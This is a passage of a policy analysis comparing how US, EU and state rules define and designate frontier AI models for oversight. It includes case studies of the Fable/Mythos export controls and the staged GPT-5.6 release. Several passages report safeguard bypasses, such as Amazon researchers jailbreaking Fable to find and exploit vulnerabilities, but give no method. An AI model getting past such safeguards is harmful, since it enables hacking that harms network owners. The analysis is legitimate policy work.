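Revenue tests have a serious flaw: they can miss companies that spend heavily but earn little. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply, and a rough guide to how many people use its models. But a company that spends $3 billion a year can afford to write a safety framework even if it has no revenue, and a thief can steal its model weights before it has any customers. The state tests also lag. A laboratory that first sells a product in February 2027 and earns $3 billion by December wouldn't count as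 large until January 2028.

If a retail group with $40 billion in revenue owns a laboratory that sells nothing, and the laboratory trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, both states treat the laboratory as large because they count the revenue of any company that controls it, directly or indirectly. That seems right, since the parent can pay for compliance. A cloud company that owns 30 percent of a laboratory and supplies most of its chips is a harder case, because SB 53 doesn't define "control". The federal bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a direct parent, which is probably a drafting mistake.

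Few universities could pay for a training run of this size. New York would exempt one that did, as long as it was accredited and engaged in academic research. SB 53 has no such exemption, and its revenue test also counts income from outside AI. A private university that takes in more than $500 million from tuition and a hospital would therefore be a large frontier developer as soon as it started training its first frontier model, while Northfield would not. A spending test would usually classify both correctly.

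SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. It can only make recommendations, so changing the revenue test would take a new law.

### Models near the current best

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. For membership purposes, its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

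In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), including Ball and Ramakrishnan, propose independent audits of the leading developers. They define frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system that is at most a year behind the state of the art on a wide range of general benchmarks. They consider the inclusion of systems, such as a model combined with software tools, the main difference from the Forum's definition. Their definition also differs in using only general benchmarks, so it excludes a model that does poorly on those but very well on a test of weapons knowledge.

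Neither definition was written as a law, but either could become one. Suppose testers score models on a 100-point index. The highest score among public models is 52 in September 2025, and new models raise it to 60 in January 2026, 66 in May and 73 in September. That month, Northfield also releases a model called Kestrel, which scores 64.

| Date | Best score a year earlier | Is Kestrel (64) a frontier model? |
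|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 52 | Yes |
| January 2027 | 60 | Yes |
| May 2027 | 66 | No |

Kestrel stops qualifying eight months after its release, although nothing about it has changed. The two definitions can also give different results when a developer restricts access to a model. If only selected customers had been able to use the 66-point model until December 2026, the Forum's 12 months would have started then. Kestrel would have qualified until September 2027, when the 73-point model reached the end of its own 12 months. Kestrel's status under the definition from Brundage and colleagues would depend on whether the "state of the art" includes models that the public can't use.

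#### What a moving definition gains

A definition based on rank among current models depends directly on performance, so a developer can't avoid it by distilling a strong model into a small one. Outdated models also drop out without anyone amending the law, which gives regulators more time for models that nobody understands well yet.

Brundage and colleagues point out that the number of models this rule covers still depends on the pace of progress. If the best score rises only from 66 to 67 in a year, a model that scores 65 is not covered, even though it is almost as good as the best. But if the best score jumps from 40 to 80, the rule covers a model that scores 41.

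#### Choosing the benchmarks

Suppose the index is the average of a coding test and a biology test. Kestrel scores 50 in coding and 78 in biology, averaging 64. The model that replaces it scores 70 and 62, averaging 66. Kestrel leaves the frontier class even though it is much better at biology, which may be the subject that worries a regulator most. It would stay if the index gave biology enough weight.

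A model's score also depends on the test settings, since longer reasoning can raise it. Kestrel might score 64 with a short time limit and 68 with a long one. A developer that wanted to avoid oversight would have a reason to report the lower score, so a regulator would need to fix the settings or run the tests itself.

#### Uncertainty before training

Like any test of capability, a moving definition can't be applied until the model exists. The 12-month delay helps a little, because the score that a model must beat in September 2027 comes from models already public in September 2026. Northfield can know that score a year ahead, but not what its own model will score, so a moving definition is a poor basis for duties that start before or during training. It could work for duties that start at release.

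#### Models that leave while their dangers remain

If Kestrel can help a novice make a toxin in April 2027, it can still do so in May. There is a good argument for dropping it by then if better models are equally easy to misuse, because anyone who wants its abilities could use one of those instead. But if Kestrel is open-weight and the better models have filters, Kestrel may still be an attacker's best option. It may also be better than those models at biology, as in the example above.

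Another defence is that regulators will have learned enough about older models. *Legal Considerations* discusses an "epistemic" definition, under which a model stops being frontier once regulators are familiar with its capabilities and risks. US chemicals law similarly distinguishes new substances from those already on an official list. But a year on the market doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested Kestrel properly, and proper tests might show that it is dangerous.

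A better rule would let models leave the general class but keep the designation for those that exceed a fixed threshold for a specific danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar, with one threshold for general capabilities and others for particular risks. A legislature could also attach the duties to the developer, making any company that had released a frontier model in the past three years responsible for all its models. Northfield would then keep its duties for Kestrel after May 2027. Someone would still have to choose the tests, run them and settle disputes about the scores, which takes far more official judgment than checking a company's revenue.

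## Designation by an official decision

Officials in both the United States and the European Union can decide that a particular model belongs under oversight. Under the US order, this is the only way to designate a model. The order uses a classified test of hacking ability and has no compute or revenue threshold. EU officials follow a published procedure and mainly deal with models that the 10^25 FLOP presumption leaves out or wrongly covers.

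### The US procedure

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, sets out these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order gave them 60 days.
2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model should become a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
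3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the model, and may help officials choose those partners.

The benchmark and threshold come from section 3(a), and the developer's options from section 3(b).

The order is vague about who decides on an individual model. Section 3(a) tells agencies to determine a threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. On a strict reading, the director only sets the threshold, and no named official decides whether a model such as Northfield's Osprey exceeds it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the director also decides on individual models. Anyone cleared to see the results could apply a threshold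 based on a test score, but one like "could break into a well-defended network" takes judgment every time, so it matters much more who decides.

The 30-day limit applies only to how long the government may have a covered model before trusted partners get it. If Northfield asks in March whether Osprey is covered, officials have no deadline to answer, and the order doesn't specify what the answer must contain.

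### What the August framework reportedly covers

In early August 2026, the White House finished the framework for carrying out section 3(b) but didn't publish it. People briefed at White House meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

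The order mentions only cyber capabilities, but the "national security risks" in this definition could include help with biological weapons. "State-of-the-art" adds a comparison with other models, so a model might exceed the NSA's threshold and still fall outside the framework because better models exist. Kestrel, in the previous section, left the frontier class for the same reason, though its dangers had not changed.

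The order does not mention open models, but the framework excludes them and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release. The government gives up little by not restricting released models, because nobody can recall published weights. Exempting open models from review before release is a bigger concession, because that is the only time a review could still lead a developer to change its plans.

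According to the same Axios report, various officials rather than a single office will carry out the review. The officials encouraged companies to share models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

All this is second-hand, and officials have been slow to confirm it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the choice of covered models among the things outsiders still didn't know. DiMolfetta reported in August that the NSA's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part.

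Commentators have filled the gap with their own definitions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes covered frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. This is a reasonable definition of a frontier model, but it doesn't mention hacking or whether the weights are open, so it could produce a very different list of models from the order or the reported framework.

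### The EU procedure

The rules are in Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act. The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which shows the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

#### Notification and rebuttal

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. If Northfield plans to train Heron with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks may be over before training begins.

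Read literally, the duty to notify depends on a model's capabilities, not on the compute used to train it. A developer whose 9 × 10^24 FLOP model matched the world's best would therefore have to notify the Commission, but it could easily claim not to have known that the model was so capable.

With its notification, a developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it has to substantiate this. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its status.

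The developer has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will exceed the threshold, but its best evidence against classification would be test results from the finished model. Northfield could forecast Heron's performance or point out that Heron will only ever do a narrow set of tasks, but neither would be as convincing as poor test scores. Article 52 doesn't specify whether Northfield could submit new arguments after training.

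#### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate capable models below the compute threshold, as well as models that developers should have notified it about but didn't. It can act on its own or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel.

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

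Osprey's student, the distilled model from the section on compute, is a good test. It took 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Suppose a panel member notices that it performs nearly as well as Osprey. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the alert would go through these stages:

- A rapporteur who needs more information for one of the panel's tasks can ask the AI Office to demand it from the developer, with the support of a third of the members. That is 20 people on a full panel.
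- A simple majority of members, 31 out of 60, must vote for the alert, which has to give reasons.
- The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures. If it decides against all of these, it closes the alert. It can ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks don't start until the alert is complete.

An alert therefore starts an inquiry, which may lead to a designation. The Commission has no deadline for finishing it, and the student model could gain many users in the meantime.

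#### The Annex XIII criteria

When the Commission considers a model below the threshold, it must take into account the criteria in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* page reproduces them. They are, in short:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
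- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and access to tools
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users in the Union
- the number of registered end users.

The annex assigns no weights to the criteria. According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the decision should rest on an overall assessment of them. The Commission would need this freedom to designate Osprey's student, which looks unremarkable by the first and third criteria because it has 30 billion parameters and took less compute than the threshold. Only the evaluations would show how much of Osprey's ability it had picked up. If the Commission simply counted how many criteria a model met, it would tend to miss the efficient models that this power is meant to catch.

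The user criteria address a different danger, since a mediocre model with a hundred million users can do widespread harm through its mistakes. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examined reach for the Commission's research centre. It is one of six studies by outside experts that the European Commission (2025) commissioned to develop practical methods for classifying models. The Commission can also amend the annex.

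#### The list and reassessment

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated under the annex may ask for a reassessment after six months if it can give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. For example, Osprey's student might qualify for removal once much better models had made its abilities ordinary. Oddly, Article 52 gives this right only to developers of models designated in this way. Newer models will overtake a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model just as quickly, but the text gives no similar right to a developer that notified the Commission of such a model and had its argument against classification rejected.

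The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model by December 2026, and no official list seems to be public. It may have designated one without publishing a list, because Article 52 sets no date for the first list. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published in mid-October, described incidents at AI laboratories as the rules' first enforcement test, so any earlier designation drew little public attention.

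### The two procedures side by side

| | US: Executive Order 14409 | EU: designation by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Classified threshold; a developer may ask about its model | Published criteria, without weights |
| Reasons | None required; agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | The Commission must give its grounds |
| Evidence | Classified tests of hacking ability | Documents, evaluations, panel alerts and the annex criteria |
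| Time limits | Up to 30 days of access; none for the decision | Two weeks to process an alert; none for the designation |
| Appeal | None under the order | Reassessment after six months; EU courts |

The EU's advantage in giving developers advance notice is smaller than it appears. Northfield can work out from public documents that Heron will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but it can't predict whether the Commission will designate a model trained with a third as much compute, because the only annex criterion with a cut-off is the one for business users. A US developer can at least ask about an unfinished model.

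The EU is well ahead on giving companies reasons for decisions and ways to appeal them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* shows that the Act borrows its safeguards from an earlier EU regulation on product checks. That regulation requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a decision and normally to give the company at least ten working days to respond before they make it. RGPD's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, an unofficial commentary, also concludes that developers can present their views and challenge decisions. A company can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it.

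The US order expressly creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A developer might try to sue under general administrative law instead, but US courts usually review only decisions that have legal consequences. A label in a voluntary scheme may formally have none, though it is disputed whether participation is truly voluntary.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says a fair American version would require officials to give the developer a written explanation of the evidence and the standard they applied, with narrow redactions for national security. The developer would also have a defined way to get any restriction lifted and could appeal to a different authority. De Mooy says companies already have such rights in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export controls. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive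 Order* makes a similar comparison with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where courts and independent experts can eventually review the records.

The NSA relies on evidence from a test that it controls, while the Commission has more kinds of evidence but may depend on the developer for much of it. The Commission can get access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to run evaluations, according to a 2026 implementing regulation on EUR-Lex. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that they made these choices. For example, if Northfield stopped testing Osprey's student after two disappointing days, its report to the Commission could be accurate even though the test was rather weak.

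### The case for testing capabilities

The argument for basing designation decisions on capability is that a model is dangerous in a given field because of what it can do. Compute, revenue and spending are only indirect signs of that, so officials don't need them if they can measure the dangerous ability directly.

Such a test would catch Osprey's student if it could hack, and clear a huge model that was poor at hacking.

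Designation by an official decision can also give developers a reason to make models safer. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent (The Next Web, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A compute threshold does not reflect this change. If officials used the same test with a threshold of 85 percent, the change would take the model off their list.

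Moonshot published the model's weights, so someone else could train it on the missing material. Officials who tested only the released version might clear a model that would reach their threshold after one more round of fine-tuning.

#### The model has to exist first

Officials can't measure what an unfinished model will be able to do. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review their model. A secret capability test makes that very hard, so De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by the classified tests.

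A late decision is also a problem for the government. If Osprey could break into other companies' systems, it could do so during in-house testing, and a thief could steal its weights before anyone decided it was covered. Northfield would probably also have announced a launch date by then, which would make any delay more expensive.

Section 3(b) partly solves this problem by letting developers ask about models under development. Northfield could submit Osprey halfway through training. A low score wouldn't show that the finished model would stay below the threshold, because the second half of training might add most of the hacking ability, but a score over the threshold would give everyone months of warning. Officials reportedly prefer models close to release, which makes the tests more accurate but loses that warning.

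#### Scores depend on the tester's effort

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. If the tester allows *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^n:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

If the threshold is a 50 percent chance of success, the model falls below it with 10 attempts, crosses it at 14 and far exceeds it with 50. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may keep making the same mistake, so the true figures would rise more slowly. But better tools, more time and a skilled human assistant can also raise the score.

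A hacking score therefore depends on both the model and the tester's budget. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave up too soon. Fixing the test settings would make decisions consistent, but to keep them meaningful, officials would have to match a serious attacker's budget and allow more attempts as computing gets cheaper.

#### One field at a time

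The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. The reported phrase "national security risks" might close this gap, but people outside the process can't tell whether it does.

There are reasonable arguments for starting with one field. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and has no comparable expertise in biology. A good test in one field is more useful than weak tests in five, and other agencies could add their own thresholds later. These arguments are weaker support for a scheme that presents its one list as *the* list of covered frontier models, because readers could easily take a model's absence from it to mean that the model is safe.

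The EU's annex covers every field but gives no detail on any of them, so the Commission has to decide case by case how to weigh a model's dangerous capability in biology, for example, against its small number of users.

### One agency as rule-maker and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and makes the final decision under it. It argues that without qualified outsiders to check the work, nobody would catch errors and the scheme would lose credibility. It proposes outside assessors, though agencies would keep the final decision.

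The best reply is that regulators often write detailed rules and then apply them. The Commission, for example, can amend the EU's compute threshold and its annex, and it also makes the designations. The NSA has a special reason to do both, because the right threshold depends on which weaknesses attackers already know about and how well current defences work, and much of that is secret. An outsider would need the same clearances and would have to learn most of it from the NSA. The director must also consult several other officials, including the head of CISA, whose agency has to defend the networks that a dangerous model would threaten.

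This addresses the complaint about combined roles better than the complaint about errors. The Commission also combines roles, but its criteria are public, it gives reasons, and a court can overturn its decision. Consultation is a weaker check because the director can ignore the advice.

If the NSA wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer has reason to complain. But if a faulty test clears a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to complain and nobody else has seen the result, so the error may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model. An outside check would therefore be most useful for models the NSA had cleared, because a right of appeal for developers would not catch those errors.

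### Three models

The definitions so far disagree most about models that are open, foreign or small. Three examples show how.

The first is a closed flagship model from a leading American company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. We assume that training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and that the company earns billions of dollars a year.

The second is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) put the model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

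The third is invented. A three-person security firm starts with an open-weight model that has 8 billion parameters. Another company trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The firm uses another 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune it on software exploits and names the result Shrike. Shrike is mediocre at most tasks but is about as good at hacking as the flagship.

| Kind of designation | Closed US flagship | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Shrike |
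|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute presumption | Yes | Only if above 10^25 FLOP | No |
| California and New York, large developers | Yes | Only if above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No |
| $1 billion annual spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Yes | Depends on Moonshot's spending | No |
| Frontier Model Forum definition | Yes | Probably | Possibly, on hacking tests |
| Within a year of the state of the art (Brundage and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
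| EU Commission decision | Not needed | Possible | Doubtful |
| Executive Order 14409 as written | If it exceeds the cyber threshold | If it exceeds the cyber threshold | If it exceeds the cyber threshold |
| August framework as reported | Probably | No | Probably not |

The flagship is easy, and almost any sensible definition would include it. It tells a legislator very little about which definition to choose.

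#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro performs near the frontier, but its training compute may fall below the EU threshold. Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, Kimi K2, gave 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, under a third of the threshold. The newer model may well have used much more. If it didn't, the Commission could still designate it based on its capabilities and number of users, and publishing the weights wouldn't prevent that. A free and open-source licence exempts some general-purpose models from part of the EU's paperwork, as SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains, but models with systemic risk aren't exempt.

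In the US, the order's text would let the NSA download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, test it and designate it a covered frontier model. The designation would have little effect, because its main consequence is early access to the model, which anyone can already download. The weights stayed private for 12 days after the model's release, but a review during that time would have required Moonshot to volunteer its model to a foreign intelligence agency. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models.

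The same article lists other tools the administration has considered, including trade restrictions on the developers, an official advisory against using their models, and liability for US companies that host them. These act on the people who use or sell a model, so they could work after its release, but they would not stop an attacker who had already downloaded the weights.

#### Shrike

Shrike is the hardest case because it is as dangerous as the flagship in the field that worries the US government most. Every rule based on size misses it. So does Brundage and colleagues' general ranking, although the separate thresholds they suggest for particular risks could cover it.

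In the EU, Shrike also has to count as a general-purpose model. It probably does if it can still hold a conversation and write ordinary software, but it doesn't if fine-tuning has left it able to do little besides hacking. Even if Shrike qualifies, the firm isn't a provider under the Commission's guidelines, because it used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission would then have no obvious company to hold to the Act's duties, even though the model is dangerous.

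The order as written handles Shrike best, because the NSA's threshold concerns only hacking ability. But the framework reportedly also requires state-of-the-art capabilities. If that means general capabilities, the framework excludes Shrike, and it excludes Shrike under any reading if the firm publishes the weights. Even if the weights stay private, the NSA would learn of Shrike only if the firm asked for a review or somebody reported it. A respectable security firm might well ask, perhaps because its customers would like to see the result, but a criminal group with the same open-weight model and 10^22 FLOP would not.

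## Voluntary review, preclearance and licensing

After officials test a model, their options depend on the kind of oversight in place. Suppose Northfield plans to release its Osprey model next week, and government testers find that it can break into hospital networks and that a simple trick gets past its safeguards.

| Kind of oversight | What Northfield must do before release | What officials can do about the bad result |
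|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the government about Osprey | Nothing, unless another law gives them a power |
| Voluntary review | Nothing, though it may offer access for testing | Ask for a delay or a fix, which Northfield may refuse |
| Preclearance | Get approval for Osprey | Withhold approval, which keeps Osprey off the market |
| Licensing | Hold a licence to develop or sell such models | Refuse the licence, suspend it or attach conditions |

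A licence for a single model is almost the same as preclearance, and people often use the words interchangeably. But a licence also lets officials act against the company after release. For example, they could suspend Northfield's licence a year later if the company guards its model's weights badly. Export controls also use licences, which permit a company to supply a controlled product or technology to foreign recipients.

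A government can also let companies release products without prior approval and keep the power to order them off the market. If officials act slowly under this system, dangerous products stay on sale, whereas under preclearance slow officials delay the release of safe ones.

### The 30-day window and section 3(c)

The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before "other trusted partners" receive it. Public release usually follows a period of partner access, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out. The order doesn't limit the length of that period. If Northfield gives the government Osprey on 1 September and officials use all 30 days, partners get it on 1 October. With six weeks of partner access, the public gets it in mid-November.

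The May draft allowed 90 days, which would have pushed Osprey's public release into January. Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie paper on regulating developers, says developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). If that period lasts three months, a 90-day delay could use up all of it and a 30-day delay a third. The loss would be smaller if rivals faced the same delay, or if the review overlapped with the developer's own final tests. Ball has a stake in the matter because he has announced a move to OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

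Thirty days may be too short for the testers, though. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review period among the order's possible gaps, along with major developers declining to take part.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models. Fenwick describes this as barring the government from making the review mandatory, which is accurate for the review itself. But section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal authority, so if an older law lets the Commerce Department require a licence for a model, section 3(c) doesn't take that power away. The department claimed such a power ten days after President Trump signed the order.

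### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

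At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

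#### The stated reason

In his letter, Lutnick warned of the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. The company later identified the trigger as a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

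Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could repeat the test because the models were publicly available. If the result is right, switching off Fable denied attackers very little that they couldn't already get from other models.

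The government's best reply is that Fable had Mythos's abilities underneath its safeguards, and officials who learned of a minor bypass on a Friday couldn't rule out that someone would find a more serious one over the weekend.

#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that certain exports need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department fairly regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

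The letter's legal grounds were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines both.

Both required a new reading of the law. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the present law doesn't cover it. The bill is weaker evidence than the department's advice, because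 legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm an existing power.

The military-intelligence regulation covers specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the choice odd. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for turning it into a worldwide restriction. The section on emerging technologies seems to fit a worldwide restriction better.

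No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, then dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic cooperated instead of suing.

#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

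The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the department lifted the export controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's list includes earlier government access to its models and safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes some of these as existing work and others as new proposals.

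Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI also thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the public had to wait for the new ones.

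### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that, while Fable was still offline, two White House offices, led by the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

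OpenAI began the limited preview the next day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the flagship version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI agreed to the preview as a short-term step and objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default".

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. OpenAI's announcement describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only received the names. But *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported, citing the company, that the government had to clear customers first. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that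 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch after further testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. That day Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

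A White House official denied that the government had given any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official also pointed to section 3(c).

### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. So does the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The argument they share comes down to four claims:

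1. Officials decided when the companies could release these models and who could use them.
2. The companies couldn't realistically refuse.
3. Officials will treat later models of similar ability in the same way.
4. A system in which companies need official approval is licensing, even if the government calls it voluntary.

The two think tanks disagree about when the system began. The Foundation for American Innovation post traces it to the executive order and treats the summer's events as confirmation. The Center for American Progress thinks that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one.

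#### Control over release

This claim is strongest for Fable and Mythos. The Commerce Department imposed an actual licence requirement on both models, so "de facto" is, if anything, too weak a term for those weeks. The White House official's statement that no permission is required is hard to reconcile with the 12 June letter.

The official has a better case for GPT-5.6, because no law kept OpenAI from launching on 26 June. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to Fortune. Lutnick had also wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of Axios's source.

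#### Whether companies could refuse

OpenAI agreed to the preview two weeks after the government took a rival's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress considers that removal an implicit threat to every future frontier model, and HSF Kramer warns that staying out of the voluntary review now carries significant risk. Neither can show that fear was the reason OpenAI agreed, and Axios's source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable shutdown.

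Anthropic gave officials a preview and let them test its safeguards, but still received the letter. This fits poorly with the Center's description of the administration as punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Other developers may find this more worrying than a punishment for refusal, since it means that cooperating before launch doesn't protect a model afterwards.

Anthropic was in a separate legal fight with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. If so, other developers could infer less from the Fable case about how the government would treat them. The request to OpenAI counts against that explanation, because OpenAI had recently signed a contract with the same department.

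#### From two cases to a general rule

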